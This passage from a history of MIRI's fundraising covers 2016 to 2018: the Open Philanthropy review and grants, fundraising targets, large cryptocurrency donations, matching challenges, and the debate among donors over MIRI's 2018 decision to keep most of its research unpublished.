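MIRI therefore kept to the theoretical approach it had defended in 2015 and concentrated on how systems reason and plan. Soares admitted that MIRI had not yet written up most of the argument for these choices, though donors could already read the criticism in detail. He gave no argument for studying reasoning and planning ahead of a system's goals.

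One reader doubted that MIRI's work was simply hard to explain. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had spent 100 hours on its work, and Christiano also knew the work well. The reader could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, and thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. Soares replied that he had answered Dewey's questions badly until late in the review. He accepted that a cautious donor might reasonably wait for clearer results.

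The reader bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. Shulman won and sent the money to MIRI. By then MIRI had received a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, which Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes.

### The missed target

With four days left, the autumn drive had raised about $384,000, just over half of its basic target. Donors gave more than $200,000 in those four days. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) put the total at $589,316 from 247 donors. MIRI later revised these figures to $589,248 from 251 donors, an average of about $2,350 each.

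This was MIRI's second-largest fundraiser, but it replaced two drives that together raised about $960,000 in 2015. It fell about $160,000 short of its lowest target. MIRI's best guess was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year. The other possibility was a real decline in support, and MIRI had noticed during the drive that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. MIRI saw weak evidence in its records that many of the usual winter donors were holding back, but it was too early to be sure.

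MIRI treated the next two months as a test of how stable its donors' support was. If they closed the gap, MIRI could assume that their support was fairly stable and quickly spend new money on researchers. If they didn't, it would need to build a longer runway before hiring many more people. It wanted to give several candidates three-month trials but could not afford them all, and it estimated that an extra $75,000 a year would probably pay for one more trial over the next 18 months.

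By 13 December donors had closed half of the gap, and by 22 December they had closed all of it. This supports MIRI's explanation that people were waiting, but the recovery was only partial. The autumn drive and the gifts that closed the gap came to about $750,000, still some $210,000 less than the two drives of 2015. (Donors had nine more days to give before the end of the year, so the final difference was probably smaller.)

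### Did the review put donors off?

Soares was worried about this before the drive ended. Excluding Open Philanthropy's grant, MIRI had received about $1.02 million that year, but had planned on $1.6 million to $2 million. He wondered whether donors now expected Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's funding, or thought Open Philanthropy wanted others to give less. The reader who made the bet with Shulman offered the simpler explanation that some people had become less enthusiastic because a respected organisation had looked closely at MIRI and published a mixed verdict.

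Either effect could plausibly occur without the other. A donor might value MIRI's research but see less need to give once it had another $500,000. Another might think MIRI still needed money but give to a different AI safety group after reading the reviews. The totals can't separate the two effects or show how much either mattered, because MIRI changed its fundraising calendar in the same year.

MIRI's income figures put a rough limit on how much the review and the grant could have reduced other donations. By 22 December, MIRI's income without Open Philanthropy was about $1.4 million, compared with $1.6 million in 2015. Even if the review and the grant had caused that whole decline, MIRI would still have gained about $300,000, since the grant was worth $500,000. Measured against MIRI's forecast, the shortfall was between $200,000 and $600,000, so in the worst case the lost gifts could have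 exceeded the grant. For that to be true, the most optimistic forecast would have to have been right and Open Philanthropy would have to have caused the entire shortfall, which is unlikely given how many winter donors were waiting.

At least two informed donors also read the criticism and gave anyway. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), gave to MIRI for the first time. He partly agreed with the review but thought the comparison with an unsupervised student was very unfair, because MIRI had done much of the work of stating its problems precisely before solving them. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy and had no part in the grant decision, also gave and said his reasons were strikingly similar to Cotton-Barratt's. Both men knew MIRI unusually well, so their donations are weak evidence of how an ordinary donor reacted.

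### The four endorsements

When MIRI announced that the gap had closed, it referred donors to recent recommendations by Dewey, Beckstead, Cotton-Barratt and Ben Hoskin. Two of the four had conducted the critical review. In a list of suggestions for individual donors, Open Philanthropy presented their choices as reasonably strong options rather than outright recommendations.

Dewey wrote that no other organisation was as fully focused on catastrophic risks from advanced AI as MIRI. He admired MIRI for working on whatever it thought most effective, though he disagreed with its judgement about what that was. He also wanted donors to make up their own minds, and advised them not to treat Open Philanthropy's funding as decisive evidence. That advice applied to anyone who took the $500,000 grant to mean that MIRI should get no more.

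Beckstead was more enthusiastic and named MIRI as his first choice for individual gifts on AI risk. He knew of at least two promising researchers whom MIRI could not afford to try out, and he thought it needed money more than FHI did, where he had worked. Christiano and Shulman had told him that the grant should have been larger. He noted that both had connections to MIRI, and that people he trusted who were unenthusiastic about it would probably say less in public.

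Cotton-Barratt's argument depended on what other people were funding. Two or three years earlier he had wanted AI safety to attract mainstream researchers, and MIRI was poorly suited to that. By 2016 others were attracting them, and he thought those others lacked talented people more than money. MIRI had candidates and had just missed its target, so an extra dollar was likely to affect how much research it did.

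Hoskin, whom MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016) described as an investment analyst, was the only one to compare the published work of many AI safety groups with their budgets. Two of the papers he considered the year's most valuable were MIRI's, including the one on logical induction, and a third was partly MIRI's. He was more confident that FHI's research would be useful, but he thought nobody else would do MIRI's. He split his main gift between the two, giving somewhat more to MIRI, where he had once interned.

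Open Philanthropy saw the machine-learning agenda as a way for MIRI to improve, but Hoskin thought it might be a mistake, since mainstream researchers could do that kind of work more easily than they could do Agent Foundations research. He also doubted that MIRI should be judged mainly by its newer staff, because good recruits can hide a decline in an organisation's older work. All four gave reasons to donate, but they didn't agree on which research was worth funding.

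The recommendations came too late to help the drive. They may have helped in December, when donors closed the second half of the gap in nine days, but many people give at that time of year anyway.

### Should the first target be small?

After the drive had ended, MIRI's Rob Bensinger (2016) discussed its slow start in a comment on the website Arbital. He wrote that he felt less inclined to give to a fundraiser that seemed to be failing. Taking a drive from 90% to 92% of its target felt better to him than taking it from 10% to 12%, though he knew that the second gift might do more good.

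For a $750,000 target, each of those steps takes $15,000, but the first closes a fifth of the remaining gap and the second only about a fortieth. Bensinger therefore suggested making the first target or two small, to give people a reason to donate early. Larger donors, who were more likely to take their time, could then pursue the bigger targets.

He thought that if a charity always set an easy first target, people might stop believing that targets meant anything. An easy target of $150,000 might also make donors complacent and leave a more important one at $600,000 out of reach, or suggest that the charity didn't need much money. MIRI had avoided a small target in 2016 because reaching it would not have been enough.

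A small target can reflect a real need. The $150,000 target of winter 2015 was the amount MIRI needed to continue its existing work without shortening its runway, and donors gave more than twice that. In summer 2015 they gave another $380,000 after passing the first target. Donors kept giving after the first target in both drives, though neither drive shows that reaching it early brought in more money.

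If MIRI had set a first target of $250,000 in autumn 2016, it could have announced a success during the drive instead of spending all six weeks short of its minimum. But its 2017 budget would have been just as hard to meet, and it would have had to explain why it still needed another $500,000. Alexei Andreev, who had helped fund the summer 2013 match, suggested separate targets for gifts below and above $1,000. Small donors could then see their own total rise, and MIRI wouldn't have to pretend that a small sum was enough.

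## 2017: cryptocurrency gifts and the largest drive

After missing its lowest target in autumn 2016, MIRI expected to return to two fundraisers a year, but it held only one in 2017, in December. That drive raised nearly four times as much as any earlier one, and about two-thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency.

### The year before the drive

According to *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI had raised $2.29 million in 2016 and planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017. Its senior staff had also become more inclined to expect artificial general intelligence fairly soon. They wanted to explore research directions outside Agent Foundations and to hire software engineers who could test ideas in code.

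On 30 May an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency network Ethereum gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether, the network's currency. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) called the gift a surprise and the largest single contribution MIRI had ever received. It was worth nearly twice Jed McCaleb's first gift of XRP. The gift may be one reason MIRI didn't hold a summer fundraiser that year, though MIRI did not say so. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) says the investor was the same person who gave far more in 2021, but MIRI's current list of top contributors lists them as two people.

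In October Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million in general support over three years, or $1.25 million a year. It had given $500,000 the year before, along with its critical review. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to a very favourable review of logical induction, the result that no outside reviewer had read in 2016. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also funded several other AI safety projects since 2016, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

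Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research after considering its advisers' opinions together. It had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One person's review had therefore made a large difference to MIRI's income, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not usually make a comparable grant to a research group on that basis alone.

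The grant worked somewhat like a match. Open Philanthropy wanted to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI told supporters in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that the increase had depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. The $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy had already awarded this money, so it did not depend on December donations. Those donations might have helped to bring in more later, since Open Philanthropy was open to increasing its support if MIRI could use the money well and also raised more from other donors.

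By the time the December appeal opened, MIRI had taken in about $3.16 million, more than its $3 million goal for the year. Excluding the ether and the Open Philanthropy payment, it had taken in about $900,000 in those eleven months.

### Ten new research staff

MIRI (2017) aimed to hire around ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, most of them software engineers. If it succeeded, it expected its budget to grow from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million a year would cover 45% of the 2018 budget and 36% of the 2019 budget, so other donors would have to pay for most of the growth.

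In 2016 MIRI had planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and then stop. It dropped that limit in 2017 because it thought each additional good researcher or engineer would be about as useful as the last. It also expected engineers to be easier to find than the people it had mostly needed until then, who could do original mathematical research with little supervision. It had discovered after the summer 2015 drive that there were few such people.

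MIRI had already hired its first two engineers, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent four years at Google. Tarleton had been lead architect at the search company Quixey and had attended the first Summer Fellows Program.

The researchers working on MIRI's machine learning agenda, from which Open Philanthropy had hoped for better results, left during 2017 on good terms for other projects. MIRI still considered the agenda's problems important, but found them less obviously tractable than its other work. The departures left it with fewer staff than it had budgeted for, and part of any hiring in 2018 would only replace those who had left.

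The appeal described the engineers' planned work in much vaguer terms than the 2015 appeal had used for type theory. MIRI said it would try out and implement some new ideas, and warned that most experiments fail. In April it had told supporters it would keep its exploratory work private until at least late 2017, because results useful for safety might also help others build advanced AI sooner.

Donors could use MIRI's review of 2017 to compare its public research progress with what Soares had predicted that March, on a scale where 1 meant "limited" and 5 "sizable". MIRI gave itself 3 for decision theory and 2 for models of the world, as he had predicted. For the problem of delegating safely to another system, which includes trusting a successor, it gave itself 4 where he had predicted 1. MIRI was rating its own work, so the ratings are better evidence of whether it was surprised than of how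 good the research was.

### The argument for funding it

MIRI also gave a new explanation of how its research might help, reasoning backwards from a good long-term future. MIRI argued that people would need time to decide what kind of future they wanted, and that they would not have that time while AGI threatened to cause a catastrophe. It thought a new technology was the most likely way to end that danger, and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have an early AGI system safely carry out a small number of scientific and engineering tasks.

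This system should have only the capabilities those tasks required, because MIRI expected every additional capability to make it harder to align. Its developers would need good security, a commitment to the common good and enough of a lead over their rivals to spend time on safety. They would also need to know which problems each part of the system was solving. MIRI did not think most approaches to AGI would allow this, so leading researchers would have to choose a suitable one well in advance. MIRI hoped its research would help them recognise it.

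The explanation is more specific than the one Soares gave in 2015, when he mainly argued that theory often proves useful before a technology exists. It also shows that MIRI's success depended on many decisions by other people. Even if its mathematics worked, a suitable project would have to exist, lead the field and use the results, and MIRI did not believe that any project met all of its conditions. MIRI described this as only the most probable way to succeed, and admitted that it had not yet written up much of the reasoning. Donors could judge whether each step was plausible, but they had no estimate of how likely the steps were together.

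### How MIRI calculated the targets

MIRI set its three targets by estimating how fast it could grow while keeping 18 months of runway. In earlier years it had aimed for one year, but it now thought a larger organisation needed more. It then assumed that about a third of the donations it would receive before 2019 would come during the December drive. MIRI (2017) specified in the version for effective altruists that this assumption excluded Open Philanthropy's support.

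The one-third figure appears to assume that the 2017 drive, the 2018 drive and gifts outside either drive would bring in roughly equal amounts. Each target therefore corresponded to a total about three times as large.

| Target | Amount | Implied donations up to the start of 2019 | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $625,000 | $1.875 million | Planned hiring in 2018, but probably slower growth or none in 2019 |
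| Mainline growth | $850,000 | $2.55 million | The full two-year hiring plan |
| Rapid growth | $1,250,000 | $3.75 million | Adding staff about twice as fast, or paying higher salaries |

MIRI did not publish the whole calculation, but the appeal contains enough figures to reconstruct the middle target approximately. If hiring went to plan, MIRI expected its reserves and the next Open Philanthropy payment to leave it with about nine months of runway at the start of 2019. It wanted eighteen. At $3.5 million a year, the missing nine months would cost

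0.75 × $3.5 million = $2.625 million.

A third of this is $875,000, close to the $850,000 that MIRI asked for. By the same calculation, MIRI would have been only three months short under its old standard of a one-year runway, and a target of about $290,000 would have been enough for the same hires. Most of the middle target was therefore meant to extend the runway rather than pay for hiring.

MIRI also changed its assumption about later gifts. In 2016 it had expected four-fifths of a year's donations to come from its drive, but now it expected about equal amounts inside and outside the drive. This allowed it to set lower targets but made the plan depend more on money that had not yet arrived. If the 2016 assumption had been right for 2018, an $850,000 drive would have led to about $1.9 million over the period instead of $2.55 million.

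MIRI wrote that the one-third figure roughly matched its experience, excluding expected grants and large surprise gifts. It thought it would be unwise to rely on surprise gifts. It also told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to give to other projects, because its reserves were much stronger than before. But it didn't know of any that it considered a better use of additional money than MIRI.

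### The poker players' match

MIRI had not offered a match of its own since January 2015, but in 2017 the poker player Dan Smith and the brothers Tom and Martin Crowley, working with Raising for Effective Giving, offered to match donations to MIRI and nine other organisations dollar for dollar. MIRI called all three men poker players, but Card Player described the Crowleys as successful daily fantasy sports players, who bet on teams they assemble from real athletes. RotoGrinders' *$2M DraftKings Fantasy Football World Championship Winner Pledged Half to Charity* puts the brothers' contributions to the drive at more than $700,000.

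The challenge opened on 9 December with a limit of $1 million, which the backers later raised to $2 million. MIRI was the only organisation on the list that worked on global catastrophic risks. The others included the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly, the Good Food Institute and funds that pay bail for people awaiting trial.

According to MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017), donors could give through the challenge's website or donate directly to MIRI and email the receipt to the organisers. MIRI recommended donating directly, particularly for US taxpayers, because it was a registered charity and could accept more forms of payment. To qualify, a gift had to arrive before noon California time on 31 December.

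MIRI could receive at most $300,000 of the matching money, and its donors had claimed all of it by 27 December. Later gifts still counted towards MIRI's fundraiser but were not matched. Donors to the ten charities had together used up the $2 million by 28 December, and another poker player, Fedor Holz, pledged $250,000 more. According to Card Player, the challenge raised over $4.5 million from 714 donors. This total is consistent with donors giving $2.25 million and the backers matching all of it.

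As with SV Gives, donations to MIRI probably brought it matching money that it would not otherwise have received, in this case up to the cap. But if MIRI's supporters had not claimed that money, the money would probably have gone to one of the other nine organisations. It is unclear how much the three backers would have given if nobody had responded.

The fundraiser total that MIRI displayed included some matching funds that backers had not yet paid. MIRI later recorded $295,899 in bitcoin from these backers, slightly less than the $300,000 match it had announced.

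### The result

By 14 December MIRI had raised $697,638 from 137 donors, passing its first target. More than half of this came from Christian Calderon, a cryptocurrency enthusiast who had given $367,575 in bitcoin. The other gifts came to about half the target. MIRI said a fundraising post by the blogger Jacob Falkovich, who matched some of his readers' gifts, had plausibly brought in over $27,000.

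MIRI passed its highest target of $1.25 million by 27 December and finished with $2,504,625, about twice that amount. Its final fundraiser page lists 358 donors, but its January 2018 newsletter lists 341. MIRI did not explain the difference. It had warned that some December donations would not arrive until January, so the higher figure probably includes donors it had not yet counted.

The largest gift was $763,970 in ether from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum. It arrived near the end of the drive and made up just over 30% of the total. Marius van Voorden, an early bitcoin investor, gave $59,251. Together with Calderon's gift and the match, the named cryptocurrency gifts came to about $1.49 million. Another 42 donors, who each gave between $5,000 and $50,000, contributed $631,595, about as much as the whole summer 2015 drive raised.

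MIRI had set its targets with a formula that allowed thirteen months for donations to reach the $2.55 million needed for the full hiring plan. The December drive raised almost that much by itself. MIRI had designed the formula for ordinary gifts and excluded surprises such as Buterin's, so multiplying the December result by three would not have been a sound way to predict donations up to 2019.

The 2017 drive remained MIRI's largest fundraiser for eight years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives a total of $3.4 million for the December 2025 drive and calls it the strongest in MIRI's history. But $1.6 million of that was matching money. Donors themselves gave about $1.8 million, less than the roughly $2.2 million they gave in 2017.

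### Why cryptocurrency holders gave in 2017

The simplest explanation for the large cryptocurrency gifts is that the donors had suddenly become much richer. *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says* (Roberts, 2018) reported that the price of a bitcoin rose from $1,000 in January 2017 to nearly $20,000 towards the end of the year. Ether also rose steeply. Someone who held $50,000 of bitcoin in January could have given away $100,000 in December and still had around $900,000 left.

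Other charities also benefited from cryptocurrency gifts in 2017. Fidelity Charitable, which distributes money to other nonprofits on behalf of its donors, received nearly $70 million in cryptocurrency, up from $7 million the year before. MIRI received roughly $2.5 million, an unusually large amount for its size. This was about 3.5% of Fidelity Charitable's total, although Fidelity Charitable helps support more than 255,000 nonprofits. MIRI's supporters evidently included unusually many early buyers of cryptocurrency, as McCaleb's gifts had already suggested.

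US tax law gave cryptocurrency holders a reason to donate their coins directly instead of selling them first. Holders who sell at a profit owe tax on the gain, at the ordinary income rate for coins held less than a year and at a lower rate for coins held longer. They don't owe this tax if they donate the coins to a charity, and the charity receives the coins' full market value.

Suppose a donor bought coins for $1,000 several years ago and they are now worth $20,000. If the donor sells them and pays 20% tax on the $19,000 gain (actual rates depend on income and where the donor lives), the tax is $3,800, which leaves $16,200 to give. If the donor gives the coins directly, the charity receives $20,000, or 23% more, at no extra cost to the donor. Donors who itemise their deductions and have held the coins for more than a year can usually also deduct the full $20,000 from taxable income, within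 certain limits.

The advantage of giving coins directly grows with the gain. If the same donor had paid $19,000 for the coins, selling them would produce a taxable gain of only $1,000 and a tax bill of $200, so the donor would have little reason to give coins instead of cash. The tax rule therefore mattered much more after a year in which prices had multiplied. A deadline at the end of December also suited donors who wanted to reduce their 2017 tax.

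The tax rule can't explain all of the giving. MIRI counted the anonymous donor of May as an international supporter, so US tax may have had nothing to do with that gift. Some American holders may not have expected to pay tax on a sale either, and they would have had no need to avoid it by donating. Roberts reported that fewer than 100 of 25,000 people in an early sample of tax returns had declared a cryptocurrency transaction. The sample must have included many people who owned no cryptocurrency, but it suggested that some holders were ignoring the rules.

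Donors must also have been enthusiastic about MIRI's work, because they could have saved the same tax by giving their appreciated coins to another charity. MIRI credited the boom and the cryptocurrency community's generosity. In 2026 it wrote that donors linked to cryptocurrency had given substantially in past boom years, and that falling prices might have reduced their support in late 2025.

### What remained without the cryptocurrency

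According to MIRI's results page, 66% of the money raised in the drive was in cryptocurrency, including the poker players' match. That is about $1.65 million, which leaves about $852,000 in other gifts. Those gifts alone would have passed MIRI's first target comfortably and its second by less than $2,000. But MIRI rounded the percentage, so they could have totaled anywhere from about $839,000 to $864,000, and it is unclear whether they would have reached the second target.

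MIRI's figure for the whole year makes the estimate less certain. MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017 and put the share in cryptocurrency at about 42%, or $2.46 million. The ether from May plus 66% of the December drive comes to about $2.66 million, which is $200,000 more. If the yearly figure is closer to the truth, more of the December money came in other forms. The total in other forms can't have been much more than $1.01 million, because the cryptocurrency gifts that MIRI named account for the rest. Under either estimate, the drive would have met the first target without cryptocurrency but missed the third.

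This subtraction assumes the cryptocurrency donors would otherwise have given nothing. Some of them might have given dollars instead, and some of the other donors might have given less without a match. It is still a useful measure of how much the boom helped MIRI.

Ordinary-money donations in December 2017 were good but not exceptional. At $852,000, they would have been a record for a single MIRI drive on their own, about 35% above the summer 2015 drive. But they were less than the two 2015 drives had raised together, and only about $100,000 more than donors gave in the 2016 drive and the weeks after it.

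Excluding cryptocurrency, MIRI's income in 2017 was about $3.4 million, which it described as one and a half times what it had raised in 2016. Much of the increase came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $750,000 more than the year before. The number of contributors, a better sign of wider support, rose by 38% to 745, nearly as many as in 2014, the year of SV Gives. MIRI also reported that small, medium and large donors had each grown in number and given more in total.

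MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, somewhat more than it had estimated in December, and took in about $3.75 million more than it spent. This surplus was larger than the budget it expected to have in 2019 after hiring ten people. In 2015 and 2016 MIRI could tell donors that its growth depended on their gifts, but at the start of 2018 its growth depended much more on whether it could find the engineers.

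## 2018: asking donors to fund unpublished research

On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. It opened its next fundraiser four days later. Since 2013 it had pointed donors to its papers as a sign of what their money funded, but it would now have much less published work to show them. When the fundraiser opened, MIRI had added only two research staff towards its goal of ten by the end of 2019.

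MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* presented both announcements together with "Embedded Agency", a new public introduction to Agent Foundations. Donors could therefore examine one part of MIRI's research in detail but had only a general description of the other.

### The published work and the new directions

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote "Embedded Agency" to explain what the problems in Agent Foundations have in common. A chess program is separate from the board, has a complete description of the position, and cannot change how it works by making a move. A machine acting in the real world, by contrast, is part of the world it is trying to predict. It is also much smaller than that world, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against one another. MIRI (2018) told donors that nobody knew how to characterise good reasoning and decision-making for such a machine,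 and that the problems it was researching were different ways of approaching this difficulty.

Some of the year's public results continued work that donors had heard about for years. MIRI studied a version of its 2013 prisoner's dilemma in which a program gets a lower payoff if it models the other program. Sam Eisenstat solved a version of the problem of trusting a successor for programs that are uncertain about mathematical statements. MIRI called these results relatively small.

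The new directions involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, which is why MIRI wanted engineers. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) traced these directions to ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself. He wrote that the new work was in the spirit of the alternative approaches MIRI had proposed in 2015, and some of it drew on ideas he had been considering then, but it stayed close to Agent Foundations.

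MIRI's most ambitious aim in this research was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning. Gradient descent makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a system to reduce its errors. The result can be a very capable system, even if nobody understands how it works or what goal it pursues. Soares compared the danger to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but easier to understand and direct at a chosen goal. It was also looking for forms of thinking that people could inspect, and experimenting with harder alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software.

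Soares expected most outsiders to think this work had no practical use, and said that for now the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments. He also wrote that anyone who was not excited by logical induction probably would not be excited by the new work. Donors could therefore judge the new work indirectly, by their opinion of logical induction, though Open Philanthropy's reviewers had disagreed about the value of MIRI's earlier mathematics.

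MIRI hoped to produce "deconfusion", which Soares described as being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. As a child he had wondered how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By the age of twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and he was no longer confused. Such progress is hard for a donor to recognise even when a charity publishes it, because, as Soares noted, such an insight usually sounds obvious once stated.

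### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

MIRI called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy covered most of MIRI's research, although MIRI continued to publish work on Agent Foundations.

One reason was a worry MIRI had raised in 2017, that work on safety might also help others build advanced AI. Soares compared two branches of mathematics to show why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If the side of a square is between 2.9 and 3.1 metres long, its area is between 8.41 and 9.61 square metres. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so MIRI could safely publish a similar discovery about AI. Probability theory can't classify a picture by itself, but researchers relied on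 it to develop machine learning systems that can. A discovery like that could bring dangerous AI closer years after MIRI published it.

Soares accepted that this mattered less if existing methods were already close to general AI, because there would be little time for MIRI's ideas to influence them. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon general AI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon.

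The worry also affected how researchers thought. Soares wrote that he and others had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to share nothing. MIRI gave no measure of the effect beyond the researchers' own impressions.

He also argued that publishing early work took time and did little good. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could wait until MIRI understood its ideas better. Some researchers had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it was doing the research.

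Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback and find it harder to recruit, and prospective donors would struggle to tell whether its work deserved support. He said MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and that one change since then was that money had become less of a constraint. The large donations MIRI received in 2017 had therefore helped make the policy possible.

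### Judging research that nobody outside could read

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, where most of the discussion was about whether secrecy would help or harm research. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for building a field but sensible for an organisation focused on its own progress. Another reader, Davidmanheim, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people who discuss a threat openly may give someone the idea of carrying it out.

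Two commenters worried about the effect on people outside MIRI. Donald Hobson pointed out that someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to learn from its work now, and suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on ways to limit what AI systems do, said it would be frustrating to spend it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Soares had acknowledged that withholding research would harm outside collaborators, and invited people working on the same problems to get in touch.

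Ben Hoskin, who had recommended MIRI in 2016, considered the policy from a donor's point of view in his yearly comparison of AI safety groups. In 2017 he had understood that MIRI would do some secret research alongside its existing programmes, not that nearly all of its work would become secret. He thought "Embedded Agency" was a very clear introduction but contained little that was new to someone who had followed MIRI's earlier work. He wrote that MIRI had published almost nothing else that year.

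Hoskin thought donors faced a dilemma. Refusing to fund secret research would encourage researchers to reveal dangerous ideas in order to raise money, but donors who paid for it on trust could not tell a group with important secrets from one that had failed to produce anything worth publishing. He did not accuse MIRI of dishonesty, and he thanked its staff for the time they spent helping him understand their work.

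Hoskin considered whether MIRI could let large donors examine the research in private and vouch for it to everyone else. MIRI had done something similar in 2016, when it presented logical induction to Open Philanthropy's advisers before publishing it. But he knew of no such arrangement for the new work, and even with one, smaller donors would have had to trust the judgement of someone who could not tell them the details.

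Hoskin had given to MIRI for many years and still considered its past work groundbreaking and hard to replace. In 2018 he gave nothing to MIRI and cited the lack of disclosure, along with its large budget and reserves. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. (He published his decision in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.)

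A researcher whose work MIRI funded later replied to him that donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone, but that secrecy should not automatically disqualify it. The researcher compared this to judging a charity by its results rather than its administrative spending. On that view, a donor should ask whether MIRI's published work was worth its whole budget and treat anything secret as a bonus. This rule is reasonable, but it would not have favoured MIRI in 2018, because MIRI's budget was growing quickly while it published less.

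MIRI's ratings of its own public progress show the change. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) contains forecasts by Garrabrant, who had taken over forecasting from Soares. On MIRI's scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Research area | Predicted for 2018 | Rating of published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Models of the world | 3 | 1 |
| Delegating to other systems | 2 | 1 |
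| Keeping a system's parts aligned | 2 | 2 |
| Other work | 2 | 2 |

Delegation had scored 4 the year before. In its review of 2018, MIRI said that more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, and warned that the ratings did not measure its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not easily foresee what it would disclose, so donors would no longer have even these self-reported ratings as a check.

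For the unpublished work, donors had only MIRI's statement that progress had been steady and significant but slower than it wanted. (In 2020 MIRI concluded that the new directions had largely failed.) Donors also had only Soares's statement that he had solved the original version of a problem about trusting a successor. In his announcement, he had promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." It was still forthcoming when MIRI published its review in 2019.

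### The targets and the ten hires

MIRI set two targets by a simple rule, which was to raise enough each year to pay for the next. It had raised about $4.3 million by 25 November and expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, or up to $5.5 million if hiring went especially well. The targets were the differences:

- mainline: $4.8 million − $4.3 million = $500,000
- accelerated growth: $5.5 million − $4.3 million = $1.2 million.

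In 2017 MIRI had set three targets between $625,000 and $1.25 million, relying on a guess about how much people would give after the drive. The new method avoided this guess but still depended on how many people MIRI would hire. It also left out the cost of moving to larger offices, which MIRI expected to be high but could not predict well.

Under this rule, MIRI's reserves grow by the same amount as its budget. MIRI expected to spend $3.5 million in 2018, so it would have taken in about $800,000 more than it spent even without a drive, and $1.3 million more if it reached the first target. It already had about a year and a half of runway. The drive funded growth, and MIRI could have continued its existing work without it.

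The lowest budget estimate for 2019 was $4.4 million, which would have allowed a target of only $100,000. MIRI considered setting that target but thought it would mislead donors about the size of the budget. Bensinger had considered a similarly easy first target after the slow 2016 fundraiser.

Hoskin normally gave little weight to a charity's wish for more than a year of runway. A reader replied that a charity with only a year of runway and one big annual fundraiser would come close to bankruptcy every year. Hoskin conceded that eighteen months, which MIRI already had, might be more reasonable.

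MIRI told donors in detail how it had spent its 2017 surplus. Most of the extra programme spending went to recruiting, mainly through all-expenses-paid workshops where computer scientists discussed the risks of AI. The eight workshops held in 2018 led to one full-time hire and four internships, and MIRI thought that about ten other participants had good prospects of joining within a year. It also spent about $170,000 on nine research interns, raised the salaries of staff who had been earning well below market rates, and paid about $300,000 to secure, renovate and furnish a new office. It spent just over $3.75 million in total that year, nearly $1 million more than it had forecast in 2017.

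Two days after the drive opened, MIRI announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in Haskell, the programming language MIRI used for much of the new work. He was one of three research staff who joined in 2018, along with Ben Weinstein-Raun and James Payor. In the appeal, MIRI still called ten hires by the end of 2019 "doable (though ambitious)", but in its later review it thought six to eight more likely. It had found many more candidates than in earlier years but had so far hired few of them.

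### The matches

Outside matching supplied about 37% of the drive total. MIRI reported exact or approximate sums for three of the four sources, and the WeTrust figure below is the remainder.

| Source | Matching money for MIRI |
|---|---|
| Poker players' Double Up Drive | $229,000 |
| Donors' employers | over $62,000 |
| Facebook and PayPal | $40,072 |
| WeTrust Spring | about $20,000 (calculated) |

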